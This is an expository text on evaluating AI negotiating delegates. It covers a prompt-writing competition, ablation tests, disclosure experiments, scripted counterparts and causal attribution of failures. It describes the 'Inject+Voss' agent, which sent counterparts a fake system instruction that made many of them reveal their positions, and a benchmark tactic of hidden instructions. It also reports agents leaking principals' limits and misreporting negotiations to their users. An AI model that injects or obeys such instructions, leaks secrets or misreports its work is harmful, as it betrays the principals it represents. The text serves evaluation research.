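A much larger experiment also held the model fixed and varied the prompts. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) ran a competition in which 278 people wrote prompts for negotiating agents. The agents all ran on GPT-4o-mini and held 180,098 negotiations. The latest version of the study appeared in PNAS in June 2026.

The final round had 197 agents and three exercises: the sale of a chair, a rental contract and an employment contract. In each exercise, every agent negotiated with every other agent in both roles, for a total of 392 negotiations per agent, so no agent could do well just by drawing weak opponents. Vaccaro and colleagues estimated that about 200 negotiations per agent were enough for a stable ranking.

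Each prompt was scored for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance. Agents with warm prompts reached agreement more often, and in the two exercises with several issues they also earned more points overall. But in negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents earned fewer points than other agents. An evaluator who looked only at completed deals would have concluded that warmth was a disadvantage.

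An invented example shows how both results can hold. In the exercises with several issues, an agent received 500 points if there was no deal. Suppose a warm agent reaches a deal in 95% of its negotiations and earns 1,700 points per deal, while a ruthless one reaches a deal in 75% and earns 1,900. The warm agent averages 1,640 points and the ruthless one 1,550. If the agents behaved the same way but received 1,500 points for no deal, the ruthless agent would lead by 1,800 to 1,690. The value of warmth therefore depends on what an agent receives when there is no deal. Curhan, one of the researchers, makes a related point in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, saying that warmth may matter less when the other side's alternatives are so poor that it will keep negotiating anyway.

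MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes two of the agents. "The Art of the Deal" was told to use ruthless tactics, and other agents often walked away from it. "Therapist 2.0" was told to build rapport and then use what it learned to get as much as possible, and it did well for both itself and its counterparts. But people who wrote warm prompts may also have written better prompts in other ways. To isolate the effect of warmth, the experimenters would have to change only the tone of a single prompt.

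Two design choices probably made the prompts matter more than they would in ordinary use. Vaccaro and colleagues set the model's randomness low so that it would follow instructions closely, and they told it to pretend it had never learned anything about negotiation. These choices were sensible for a contest between prompts, but in an ordinary product the model's own habits and chance would explain more of the variation.

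The participants' goals were also less uniform than in the Camry experiment. The judges rewarded an agent's own gains, the joint gains, the impression it left on its counterpart and the speed of agreement. Someone who wrote a ruthless prompt may have lacked the skill to judge what works, or may have had different preferences and cared only about winning points. The agent's results would look the same in either case.

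"Inject+Voss", one of the most successful agents at claiming value, exploited a weakness in GPT-4o-mini, the model that every agent in the competition used. It sent its counterpart what looked like a system instruction to list three offers, from the counterpart's opening offer to its best and final one, and promised that the answer would stay hidden. Many agents complied and revealed their positions. The participants behind these agents had written ordinary prompts and lost money because the model couldn't tell a genuine instruction from an opponent's trick. In a competition with only one model, this loss looks like the result of different prompts. If the organisers had run the same prompts on a second model that ignored such messages, the advantage of "Inject+Voss" would have shrunk, and they could have traced much of the loss to GPT-4o-mini.

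## Finding which part of the delegation failed

Comparing models shows which delegate does worse, but not why. The delegate may misunderstand its principal, distrust the other side or bargain badly. To find out, an evaluator can remove one possible cause at a time, keep the principals and cases the same, and see how the principals' score changes.

| Change | If the score rises | If it stays the same | If it falls |
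|---|---|---|---|
| Give delegates their principals' true utilities in place of an interview | They knew too little about their principals | They knew enough, or can't use what they know | Exact figures make them bargain worse, or they leak them |
| Give all delegates the same objective | Rival objectives caused part of the loss | The delegates are miscoordinating | They lacked information about the other principals |
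| Reveal the other side's preferences | They missed deals because they knew too little about each other | They had already worked out what mattered, or can't use it | They use the information to demand more |
| Make promises binding | They couldn't rely on each other | Trust was not the obstacle | They lock themselves into incompatible demands |
| Replace the counterpart with a fixed script | The old counterpart caused part of the loss | The fault is probably in the delegate | The script is a tougher opponent |
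| Let principals approve the final deal | Delegates were accepting deals their principals would refuse | The deals were acceptable, or principals defer to their delegates | Principals refuse good deals |

An unchanged score is the hardest result to interpret, because one fault can hide another. If delegates bargain so badly that their deals are close to random, better information about their principals won't change the score until their bargaining improves.

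### Why the losses depend on the order

Suppose the best feasible outcome scores 100. Delegates that have only interviewed their principals reach 70, and the same delegates reach 90 when the evaluator gives them the true utilities. Missing information then accounts for 20 points of the shortfall, and bargaining accounts for the other 10.

The evaluator could also remove the bargaining first. She records what the delegates believe their principals want, computes the best deal for those beliefs, and scores that deal by the true utilities. Suppose it scores 85.

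| | Delegates know the true utilities | Delegates have only an interview |
|---|---|---|
| A computer picks the best deal | 100 | 85 |
| The delegates bargain | 90 | 70 |

In this order, missing information accounts for a loss of 15 points (from 100 to 85) and bargaining for another 15 (from 85 to 70). The figures depend on the order because each fault makes the other worse. A delegate that wrongly treats delivery by Friday as essential may agree to pay too much for it, or may insist on it until the talks collapse. The computer can make only the first mistake because it does not negotiate.

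Better interviews alone would therefore gain 20 points and better bargaining alone would gain 15, but the two together would gain only 30. Shapley averaging would assign 17.5 points to better interviews and 12.5 to better bargaining. A firm that can afford only one of the two repairs should compare their separate gains of 20 and 15 points instead of these averages.

All of these figures divide the total shortfall from the best feasible outcome, which is larger than the delegation loss if the principals would also have fallen short. If the principals would have reached 80 by themselves, the inherited loss is 20 and the delegation loss is 10. Delegates with the true utilities would then do 10 points better than the principals, even though their bargaining would still fall 10 points short of the best feasible outcome. It would be wrong to call that shortfall a delegation loss, because the principals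 would have bargained even less well.

### What delegates know about their principals

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel to Project Deal, examined the gap between the preferences people express in an interview and their real ones. Employees in six offices each brought a book they wanted to give away and talked briefly with Claude about what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched, haggled and made deals on an open trading floor, aiming to get everyone a book they would enjoy.

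Participants also ranked ten books themselves, so Anthropic could check how well each agent understood its principal. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking matched the participant's on 61% of pairs of books, or about 27 of 45. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, though random guessing would match 22 or 23 pairs.

This level of accuracy can lead to many bad trades in a market. Suppose two agents each hold a book and are considering a swap. If each has a 61% chance of being right about which book its principal prefers, and their errors are independent, a swap that both agents favour benefits both people only about 37% of the time (0.61 × 0.61). The real figure may well be higher, because agents can limit themselves to swaps in which they have high confidence. A ranking also treats all pairs alike, so misordering two books that someone likes almost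 equally counts as much as placing a book they would never read above their favourite.

Anthropic found that the agents traded well. The market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about their participants. Likewise, in the invented example, missing information caused more of the loss than poor bargaining. This suggests that a longer interview, or a question to the participant before each swap, would help more than training the agents to bargain.

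It also suggests that much of the shortfall was a delegation loss, because people who swap books in person don't need an interview to learn their own taste. They might still choose badly among books they have never heard of, and an agent that knows the books could do better. Comparing these two effects would require a group of employees who swapped for themselves.

Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with other models and other instructions. The model affected an agent's negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did, as in Project Deal. This is compatible with the finding about information, since a stronger model could get better books for its own principal without improving the overall match between books and readers.

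Giving an agent the true utilities doesn't guarantee good decisions either. In *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026), pairs of language models bargained over the price of a single good, and each agent was given its own exact value or cost. In 13 of 270 negotiations, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept an offer that would have lost it money. In one case, the good was worth 41.4 to the buyer, which tried to accept a price of 55 even though it had calculated the loss and written that it should refuse. The model wrote that it should refuse in 11 of the 13 cases. A longer interview wouldn't correct this fault, but a simple software check blocked all 13 deals.

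### A shared objective and binding promises

To test for miscoordination, the evaluator tells every delegate to maximise the principals' total utility. The delegates then have nothing to compete for, so any remaining loss comes from a failure to act together. Yao and colleagues ran a similar test with a shared stock of resources. Even when the agents' goals were fully compatible, miscoordination led to excess orders that ruined 6.9% of rounds.

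Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives a reason to expect some failures of this kind. Agents work together efficiently when one can use another like a tool, with a well-defined request and result. They have trouble when they must treat each other as long-lived peers with no clear hierarchy, which is the usual relationship between two people's delegates. When the evaluator gives the delegates a shared objective, she should therefore not also put one in charge, because she wouldn't know which change helped.

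Delegates with a shared objective also need more information than delegates with separate objectives. Suppose one passenger in the route game prefers the motorway and the other prefers the beachfront. Two cars that each follow their own passenger will take different roads without any planning. If both cars must maximise the passengers' total utility, each needs to know what the other passenger wants, and a wrong guess may put them on the same road. A fair comparison of shared and separate objectives therefore gives the delegates everyone's utilities in both cases.

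If the loss disappears when the delegates share an objective, the delegates may still not be at fault, since they may have been given conflicting objectives by principals who are rivals themselves. Testing whether the principals would have handled the rivalry better requires having them play each other directly.

Letting delegates make binding promises tests whether they failed because they could not rely on each other. In Sourbut and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma, two faithful delegates defect for this reason. If software carries out whatever pair of moves they both sign, they can commit to cooperating and raise their payoffs from 0.05 to 0.95 each. An improvement of this size would show that the delegates were willing to cooperate but had no way to enforce an agreement. If the people they represent are strangers, they would probably have had the same problem acting for themselves, so the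 loss is inherited. Old business partners might have trusted each other, in which case delegation removed the trust that had protected them.

If enforcement changes nothing, the delegates may not have looked for a joint plan, or they may disagree about which plan is fair, as Ann's and Ben's delegates did with their incompatible minimums. Enforcement can also do harm if it lets one side commit without the other. The assistants that could not sell below $740 or pay more than $660 lost their sale because those commitments were binding. To avoid this problem, the test should make promises binding only when both sides have signed.

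### Revealing the other side's preferences

Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem shows that bargainers who keep their values secret may be unable to complete every worthwhile trade. Erdogan and colleagues tested whether delegates do better when they know each other's values. They used ten language models and varied what the agents knew while keeping the markets, instructions and rules the same.

One setting was a *double auction*, in which buyers and sellers all name prices at once and cannot revise them afterwards. Three buyers and three sellers each want to trade one unit. The software ranks the buyers' bids from highest to lowest and the sellers' asking prices from lowest to highest, and pairs them in that order. A pair trades at the midpoint of its two prices if the bid is at least as high as the asking price. Trading stops at the first pair whose bid is below the asking price.

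With the least disclosure, each agent knew only its own value or cost. Coarse disclosure added the rankings of buyers by value and sellers by cost. Full disclosure added every exact value and cost. The table shows the share of the maximum total gain that copies of the same model achieved over 30 markets.

| Model | Coarse disclosure | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
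| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

Full disclosure lowered the total for nine of the ten models, all but Gemini 3.7 Flash. It also lowered the total in all six combinations of different models that Erdogan and colleagues tried, by 4.9 to 14.6 percentage points.

Private information can't fully explain these losses, because they grew when the information was disclosed. Under full disclosure, seller agents running on every model asked for higher markups over their costs, and buyer agents running on every model except Gemini 3.7 Flash offered less relative to their values. Suppose a seller's cost is $30 and a buyer's value is $70. If they know only their own figures, the seller might ask $45 and the buyer might offer $55, and they trade at $50. If they know both figures, the seller might ask $60 because the buyer could pay $70, and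 the buyer might offer $40 because the seller could accept $30. They don't trade, and they lose a joint gain of $40. Each agent had all the facts and would have done better by matching the other's price, so the failure was in their bargaining.

The theorem is still correct that, without secrecy, some set of rules can produce every worthwhile trade. But when both agents name a price once, at the same time, each has to guess how the other will want to divide the gain, and exact figures give them more to fight over. Erdogan and colleagues had no human traders, so we don't know whether people with the same figures would also have overreached. If so, part of the loss is inherited.

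Erdogan and colleagues also measured where in the process the gains disappeared by comparing the final outcome with the best opportunity the agents had identified. In the auctions, this is the gain if every profitable pair had traded, whatever prices the two sides had named. It stayed above 99% of the maximum for every model under both coarse and full disclosure. The agents' prices therefore matched the right buyers with the right sellers, and nearly all the loss came from pairs whose prices didn't meet. If the best opportunity had also been poor, the evaluator would look for a fault in how the agents search for deals.

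The same comparison is useful when every negotiation ends in a deal. In the single-good bargaining, Erdogan and colleagues scored each deal for how evenly it divided the gain. If the seller gets a share s, the score is

4 × s × (1 − s)

Deals are scored on how evenly they split the surplus, with an equal split scoring 1 and a 95–5 split scoring 0.19. With six messages per negotiation, full disclosure raised Grok 4.7's agreement rate from 80% to 100% but lowered the average score of its deals from 0.89 to 0.17. The score of the most even price proposed during the talks rose from 0.79 to 0.97, so the agents proposed fair deals but settled on lopsided ones. Whichever side spoke first took most of the gain. An evaluator who measured only the joint surplus would record full disclosure as a success, because no sale failed.

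Disclosure helped in other cases. When agents traded ten kinds of goods instead of two, full disclosure beat coarse disclosure for nine of the ten models, and GPT-5.1 rose from 63.8% to 80.4% of the maximum. Good trades are harder to find among ten goods, so exact values are more useful. Exact values also help when the two sides have very little to gain. In one negotiation with the least disclosure, a seller with a cost of 22.4 claimed that an offer of 25 was below its cost. The buyer, which valued the good at 26.6, accepted this claim and raised its offer only to 26, which the seller also refused. Full disclosure would have shown that the seller's claim was false. In markets with such small gains, it improved the result for all six combinations of different models.

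Who receives the information also matters. In a further test, a third copy of the model acted as a mediator, with instructions to maximise the total gain, and proposed a trade that both agents could accept or refuse. For all four models tested, the mediator did best with full disclosure and came close to the maximum, while agents that negotiated directly in the same markets did better with coarse disclosure. The mediator had a different goal and different rules from the negotiators, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of who receives the information. But it suggests that an evaluator who sees a loss after revealing everyone's preferences should try revealing them to a neutral party before concluding that the information is useless.

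The figures are limited because all the models ran with low reasoning effort, and the confidence intervals cover differences between markets but not between repeated runs of the same market. Drops of 30 points are unlikely to be noise, but the 1.6-point drop for Claude Sonnet 5 might be.

### Replacing the counterpart with a script

When two delegates fail to agree, either may be at fault. The evaluator can replace one with a fixed program, as *TERMS-Bench* does. In SovereignNegotiation-Bench, the benchmark in Liu's *Faithful Delegates?*, the program responds to the other delegate's words as well as its offers.

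The benchmark has 252 situations, such as refund disputes, medical bills and the sale of used goods. Each appears once with each of seven tactics by the counterpart, which makes 1,764 scenarios. One tactic is ordinary cooperation. Two change the counterpart's offers, so that it opens very low or falsely claims its offer is final. The other four change only its language. It probes for secrets, invents a deadline, cites a rule that doesn't exist, or hides an instruction to the agent in its message.

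Because the opening offers and concessions stay the same under these four tactics, any difference in results must come from the wording or from chance. The hidden instruction did the most damage, lowering the rate of *faithful success* (the correct outcome without a breach of loyalty, authority or confidentiality) by an average of 12 percentage points across 17 models. The invented deadline and invented rule made almost no difference.

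The script also makes it possible to measure the effect of a single sentence. Liu scores each deal on a scale from 0, the principal's limit, to 1, the best terms a faithful agent could get. A careful rule-based agent averaged 0.70. When it used the same strategy but added one sentence revealing its principal's limit, its average fell to 0.00. Liu then added such a sentence to the first message from each of two language models. In scenarios where the model had not revealed the limit on its own and reached a deal both with and without the added sentence, the sentence lowered the score by 0.30 for one model and 0.32 for the other.

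The careful rule-based agent achieved faithful success in 92% of the test scenarios, while the language models ranged from 6% to 75%. This is good evidence that the scenarios are solvable and that the failures come from the models. The rule-based agent had an advantage, though, because Liu wrote it knowing how the benchmark names sensitive documents.

Using a scripted counterpart makes the test more controlled but less realistic. The loss from disclosure is 0.70 because Liu programmed the counterpart to offer exactly the revealed limit and never go higher. Liu acknowledges that today's language models often fail to exploit a limit they know, so the same disclosure would probably do less harm against them. But a clever opponent might infer the limit from the pattern of an agent's concessions, which the benchmark doesn't score. The messages come from templates, and an agent could do well by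 learning the patterns of this one program.

A script also has no principal who can gain or lose. The benchmark can therefore show that a delegate serves its own side badly, but it can't measure joint surplus or miscoordination. Two delegates might each do well against the script and still fail with each other, for example if both wait for the other to concede first. The evaluator therefore has to observe delegates both separately and together, as with the capability estimates of Sourbut and colleagues. If a delegate does badly in both settings, the evaluator should fix it before studying the interaction.

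### Letting principals approve the deal

The last change gives principals a veto. If their results improve, the delegates had been agreeing to things their principals didn't want. Liu's benchmark includes a simulated principal who lets the agent accept good offers without asking but requires it to ask about weaker ones. In 30% of the situations, the principal raises the minimum it will accept partway through. Of the agreements the language models reached after the minimum rose, 13% met the old minimum but not the new one. Requiring the principal's final approval would catch these deals.

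Approval comes too late to prevent other faults. Liu tried a guard in code on one model to stop the agent from taking binding steps without permission. The guard removed nearly all the unauthorised agreements, but the agent still revealed its principal's secrets in its messages. A principal who sees only the final offer can't tell that she would have got a better one if her agent hadn't revealed her limit.

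Liu's simulated principal also never makes a mistake about what she wants, and real people are easier to sway. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts did a realistic statistical analysis with an AI coding agent. 86% of the time, they chose the option the agent favoured. That option was assigned at random, so the analysts' own views can't explain such a high figure. Judgement calls like these often have more than one reasonable answer, and people may resist more when a deal would plainly cost them money. The players in the chip-trading games did change some of the trades an AI advisor suggested.

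If approval leaves the score unchanged, the evaluator needs to know whether the principals were really checking the deals. She can test this by occasionally having the delegate recommend a deal that is clearly bad by the principals' own stated preferences, and counting how many principals refuse. If most accept, the veto isn't working as a check, and the unchanged score is no evidence that the delegates' deals were good. If they refuse the bad deals and many good ones too, she should look at what the delegates told them, since Pan and colleagues found that agents sometimes misreport a negotiation to their own users.

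## Moving from average differences to the cause of one failure

All of these tests compare averages over many negotiations, but a seller whose sale has just fallen through wants to know whether her delegate caused the failure. Suppose she is one of the opposed principals in the invented swapping experiment, who fail in 40% of negotiations when they negotiate for themselves and in 45% when delegate Y acts for them. The delegation loss of 5 percentage points is an average for the group, so she can't use it to determine whether she would have lost this sale anyway.

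*The Probability of Causation* (2017) illustrates the gap with aspirin. If Ann has a headache, she can learn from a large randomised trial how much aspirin would improve her chance of recovery. But if she takes aspirin and recovers, she can't learn from the trial whether the aspirin was the reason, because some people recover without it.

### The probability of necessity

Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, study the *probability of necessity*, which is the chance that an event would not have occurred without a suspected cause, given that both did occur. For the seller, it is the chance that a failure seen with delegates would not have happened without them. Let d be the failure rate with delegates and h the rate in direct play. If the evaluator assigns disputes at random, the probability of necessity (PN) lies between two bounds:

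max(0, d − h)/d ≤ PN ≤ min(d, 1 − h)/d

In 100 disputes, delegates fail in 45 and people in 40. PN is the share of the delegates' failures that people would have settled. Even if all 40 of the people's failures are among the delegates' 45, people would have settled the other five, so PN is at least 5/45, or about 11%. But the 60 disputes that people settle could include all 45 of the delegates' failures, so PN could be as high as 100%. A larger sample would not narrow this range. Tian and Pearl proved that these bounds are the tightest possible without other kinds of data or further assumptions.

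The lower bound also equals 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the *relative risk*, d/h. Courts have often required a relative risk above 2, which guarantees a PN above 50%. The opposed principals' relative risk is only 1.125. Compatible principals fail in 10% of direct negotiations and 30% of those handled by Y, so their relative risk is 3 and PN is at least 67%. A relative risk below 2 doesn't rule out the delegates as the likely cause of a failure, however, because PN may be far above its lower bound.

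The lower bound is exact only if delegates never prevent a failure that the principals would have had. This is doubtful, since delegates may settle where their principals would have bluffed and walked away. If delegates prevent some failures, they must also create the same number of extra ones, since the net difference is five.

An evaluator can narrow the range by sorting the disputes into groups. *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) derives tighter bounds from additional measurements of this kind. Suppose half of the 100 disputes are about price and half are about delivery dates.

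| Disputes | People fail | Delegates fail | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 about price | 70% | 50% | 0% to 60% |
| 50 about delivery | 10% | 40% | 75% to 100% |
| All 100, using both rows | 40% | 45% | 33% to 78% |

A seller whose delegate failed to agree on a delivery date now has good reason to think she would have agreed on one herself. In price disputes, delegates fail less often than people, which refutes the assumption that delegates never prevent failures.

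When principals choose for themselves whether to delegate, records of their choices can add to the evidence from an experiment. Tian and Pearl illustrate this with an invented lawsuit over a man who chose to take a drug and died. In an experiment, 16 of 1,000 patients died with the drug and 14 of 1,000 died without it, which shows only that the drug caused at least 12.5% of the deaths among patients given it. Among patients who chose for themselves, 2 of 1,000 users and 28 of 1,000 non-users died. The experiment implies that 28 of these 2,000 patients would die without the drug. The 28 non-users who died account for all of them, so the drug must have killed both users who died. Records of which disputes firms give to delegates could be just as informative, provided that the experiment covers the same kinds of disputes.

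### Replaying the same disputes

The evaluator learns more by running the same 100 disputes with delegates and with direct play. The table's middle column gives invented results from such a paired replay. The outer columns show the two extreme patterns that would produce the same failure rates.

| Who fails | Delegates prevent no failures | Paired replay | Delegates prevent as many as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
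| Both | 40 | 25 | 0 |
| Only the delegates | 5 | 20 | 45 |
| Only the people | 0 | 15 | 40 |
| Neither | 55 | 40 | 15 |
| Share of delegates' failures absent in direct play | 11% | 44% | 100% |

In the paired replay, the delegates had 45 failures, 20 of which did not occur in direct play. They also prevented 15 failures that did, so the net difference is still five. Small differences between averages can therefore hide large effects on individual disputes, much as people and GPT-4o earned similar totals from very different trades. If the principals could predict which disputes suit delegates and delegate only those, they might cut their failures to 25.

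Pairing also makes the estimate of the net difference somewhat more precise, because people and delegates tend to fail in the same disputes. Its standard error is about 5.9 percentage points, compared with 7.0 if people and delegates had each handled a separate set of 100 disputes. But a difference of 5 points could still easily arise by chance. If delegates were equally likely to create and prevent failures, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 15 would occur about half the time.

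### Chance differences between runs

Some of those 20 failures may be due to chance. Suppose the evaluator runs the same delegates twice on each of 100 disputes, and they have a 45% chance of failing each time. In about 25 disputes (0.45 × 0.55), the delegates will fail the first time and succeed the second. If she mistook the second run for a different treatment, she would count those 25 failures as created by the first run.

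This happened in a test of *CausalOdyssey* (2026), a system of AI agents that ranks the rare diseases a patient might have. The researchers removed one agent at a time and reran the system on 624 patients. The removed agents act only after the ranking is complete, so they can't affect it. Yet the share of patients whose correct disease came first changed by up to 2.4 percentage points. In one comparison, the result changed for 57 patients, and an agent that was still in place had scored all 57 differently in the two runs.

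Setting the model's randomness to zero doesn't eliminate variation between runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times each on 500 tasks. The gap between an agent's best and worst run was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and it did not disappear at the zero setting. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% in at least one of five attempts and 15.5% in all five. A 5-point delegation loss measured from single runs could easily be this kind of noise.

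To measure the noise, the evaluator reruns the same delegates on the same disputes. Suppose 12 of the 100 disputes fail in the first run and succeed in the second. She should then expect about 12 disputes in which only the delegates fail, even if people and delegates have the same chance of success in every dispute. The paired replay had 20, which is eight more than expected. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) proposes reporting the *intraclass correlation*, which is the share of the variance that comes from differences between tasks rather than between runs. In this example it is about 0.52.

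She also has to decide what counts as the same failure. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) reran 536 failures by teams of AI agents with the randomness setting at zero. A full rerun reproduced the original type of failure 68% of the time. Replaying the recorded events up to a chosen point and running only the rest live raised this to 81%. Full reruns turned at most 6.9% of failures into successes within three attempts, so most reruns that didn't reproduce the original type must have failed in another way.

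Reruns that agree with one another may still differ from the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored saved copies of tasks in which software tools failed at random. Five copies of each task always behaved alike, but they differed from the original run in 9 of 24 cases at a 5% failure rate and in 20 of 24 at a 20% rate. The saved copies did not include the original run's position in its random number sequence, and restoring that position removed every difference. An evaluator should therefore check that an unaltered replay matches the original run before changing anything.

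Even a perfect replay may not give a single answer to what would have happened. Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues that changing a model's prompt and rerunning it gives a range of possible outcomes, each with a probability. Suppose a failed delegate's prompt included the line "never go below $740". Without the line, 70 of 100 reruns end in a sale, and with it, 40 do. Without the line, this delegate would have had a 70% chance of making a sale, but the line raised the failure rate by only 30 points, from 30% to 60%.

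### Why people are harder to replay

A seller's second attempt with the same buyer doesn't repeat the conditions of her first, because she remembers how much he was willing to concede. Tian and Pearl warn that decisions based on their bounds require the conditions behind the outcome to stay constant. They consider this assumption reasonable for a patient's genes, but less so for economic agents who react to each other.

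When the evaluator assigns the payoffs (induced values), she can have 20 new pairs of people play the same dispute. Their failure rate shows how hard the dispute is for people with those payoffs, but not what the original pair would have done. When the principals have real preferences, new people can't stand in for them. The evaluator can instead have a random half of the pairs play before their delegates and the other half after, without revealing the delegates' results. Each pair still gets only one first attempt, so she can't tell whether the result reflects luck or their usual behaviour.

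### When the deal would have failed anyway

In 25 of the paired disputes, both the delegates and the people failed. The delegates may still have started the fight that ended the talks. Suppose they exchanged ultimatums on Monday and broke off negotiations, but their principals would have quarrelled over the same issue on Friday. The failure is then *overdetermined*, meaning it had more than one sufficient cause.

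Lawyers use the *but-for test*, which asks whether the outcome would have occurred without the suspected cause. By this test, the delegates did not cause the failure, and the loss is inherited. But it seems odd to say they had nothing to do with it. Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, discuss a house that burns down in one fire shortly before a second fire would have reached it. Most people would call the first fire the cause, even though the second would have burned the house down anyway.

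Halpern and Pearl's definition of *actual causation* lets us apply the but-for test under altered circumstances, as long as these don't interfere with the process that really produced the outcome. If the principals had never quarrelled, the deal would have depended on the delegates' ultimatums. The ultimatums are therefore an actual cause of the failure, even though better delegates would still not have saved the deal.

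The same problem arises between two delegates. In the first bicycle sale, the seller would take as little as $650 and the buyer would pay up to $750. Suppose the seller's delegate invents a minimum of $760 and the buyer's delegate invents a maximum of $640. Correcting only one limit wouldn't allow a sale, because the other would still rule out every price that suits both people, so neither invented limit counts as a cause of the failure under the but-for test.

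Under Halpern and Pearl's definition, each limit is a cause, because the sale would have depended on it if the other delegate had been honest. Halpern's stricter definition, in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), allows us to hold other facts at their actual values but not to change them. Under this definition, the two limits together are the cause, and each is only part of it.

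Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, add a *degree of responsibility*, equal to 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the suspected cause. A voter in an 11–0 election has a degree of 1/6, because five others must switch before that vote could change the result. In a 6–5 election, each voter on the winning side has a degree of 1.

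The table compares the bicycle sale with the earlier version in which the assistants' limits were $740 and $660.

| | Limits of $760 and $640 | Limits of $740 and $660 |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections that save the sale | Both together | Either one |
| But-for test | Neither limit is a cause | Each limit is a cause |
| Halpern and Pearl | Each limit is a cause | Each limit is a cause |
| Halpern's revision | Each limit is part of a cause | Each limit is a cause |
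| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 each | 1 each |
| Shapley share of the $100 loss | $50 each | $50 each |

The degree of responsibility shows how much the outcome depended on one delegate alone. The more extreme limits get the lower degree, so it doesn't measure how badly a delegate behaved.

The verdicts also depend on how the evaluator describes the case. If the seller's delegate walks out before the buyer's delegate has named a limit, a description that records who ended the talks makes the seller's delegate the only cause. Halpern and Pearl welcome this dependence because it shifts the argument to which description is better. Critics have proposed many rival definitions, and *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (Beckers, 2021) adds another. The first row of the table is the most useful for repairing the delegates, and it doesn't require choosing a definition.

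Testing one correction at a time can give the wrong answer in both cases. With limits of $740 and $660, either correction alone recovers the full $100, so the two effects seem to add up to $200. With $760 and $640, neither correction alone recovers anything. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, recommends Shapley averaging to avoid such double-counting. In a simulated failure that needed two bad steps, he estimated their shares at 0.44 and 0.45. But Shapley shares are the same in both bicycle sales, so they don't show whether one correction is enough.

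In *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) instead look for all the smallest sets of corrections that restore success. They tested this on 24 arithmetic problems solved by four agents, with deliberate errors in the messages. Correcting one message at a time missed every case in which two messages had to change. Trying pairs as well found the right sets in all 24 problems. But the method needs a correct version of each message, and it excludes pairs in which one message influences the other. Negotiators constantly respond to each other, so it may be better to correct a delegate's limit for the whole negotiation. With two delegates, the evaluator needs to test only four combinations of corrected and uncorrected limits, repeating each enough times to allow for chance.

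### Cause and blame

A delegate or principal can cause a failure without deserving blame for it. Chockler and Halpern define a *degree of blame* as the degree of responsibility a person should have expected, given what they knew before acting. Suppose a seller tells her delegate to claim a $760 minimum. She thinks there is a 70% chance that the buyer's delegate will be honest and a 30% chance that it will claim a $640 maximum. Her responsibility for a failed sale would be 1 in the first case and ½ in the second, so her degree of blame is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × ½ = 0.85, whatever the buyer's delegate then does.

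Blame may depend more on what a person should have known than on what they knew. Chockler and Halpern give the example of a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for patients with high blood pressure. The doctor's degree of blame is zero based on what the doctor knew, but high if the doctor should have checked the literature. A firm is in a similar position if it uses delegates without looking at published tests of how often those delegates invent limits. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out a person's intentions and alternatives, so their degree of blame is not a moral judgement.

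Legal liability normally requires a but-for cause, but people's judgements of cause and blame depend on other things too. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked people about an AI system that hacked bank accounts after a user told it to make money. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants in their first study rated the AI's causal role at 80 and the user's at 42. In a later study, participants who read that the user had ordered the hacking rated the AI at 62 and the user at 82 for causation, and the AI at 47 and the user at 87 for blame. Yet their ratings of how likely the harm would have been without the AI and without the user did not clearly differ.

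When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, with an AI giving the instruction and a person doing the hacking, participants judged the person more causal than the AI that had done the same hacking. Adding the AI's developer to the story reduced the causal role participants assigned to the user but not to the AI. Jurors might therefore judge two failed negotiations differently because of who acted and how much freedom the delegate had, even if the probability of necessity was the same in both.
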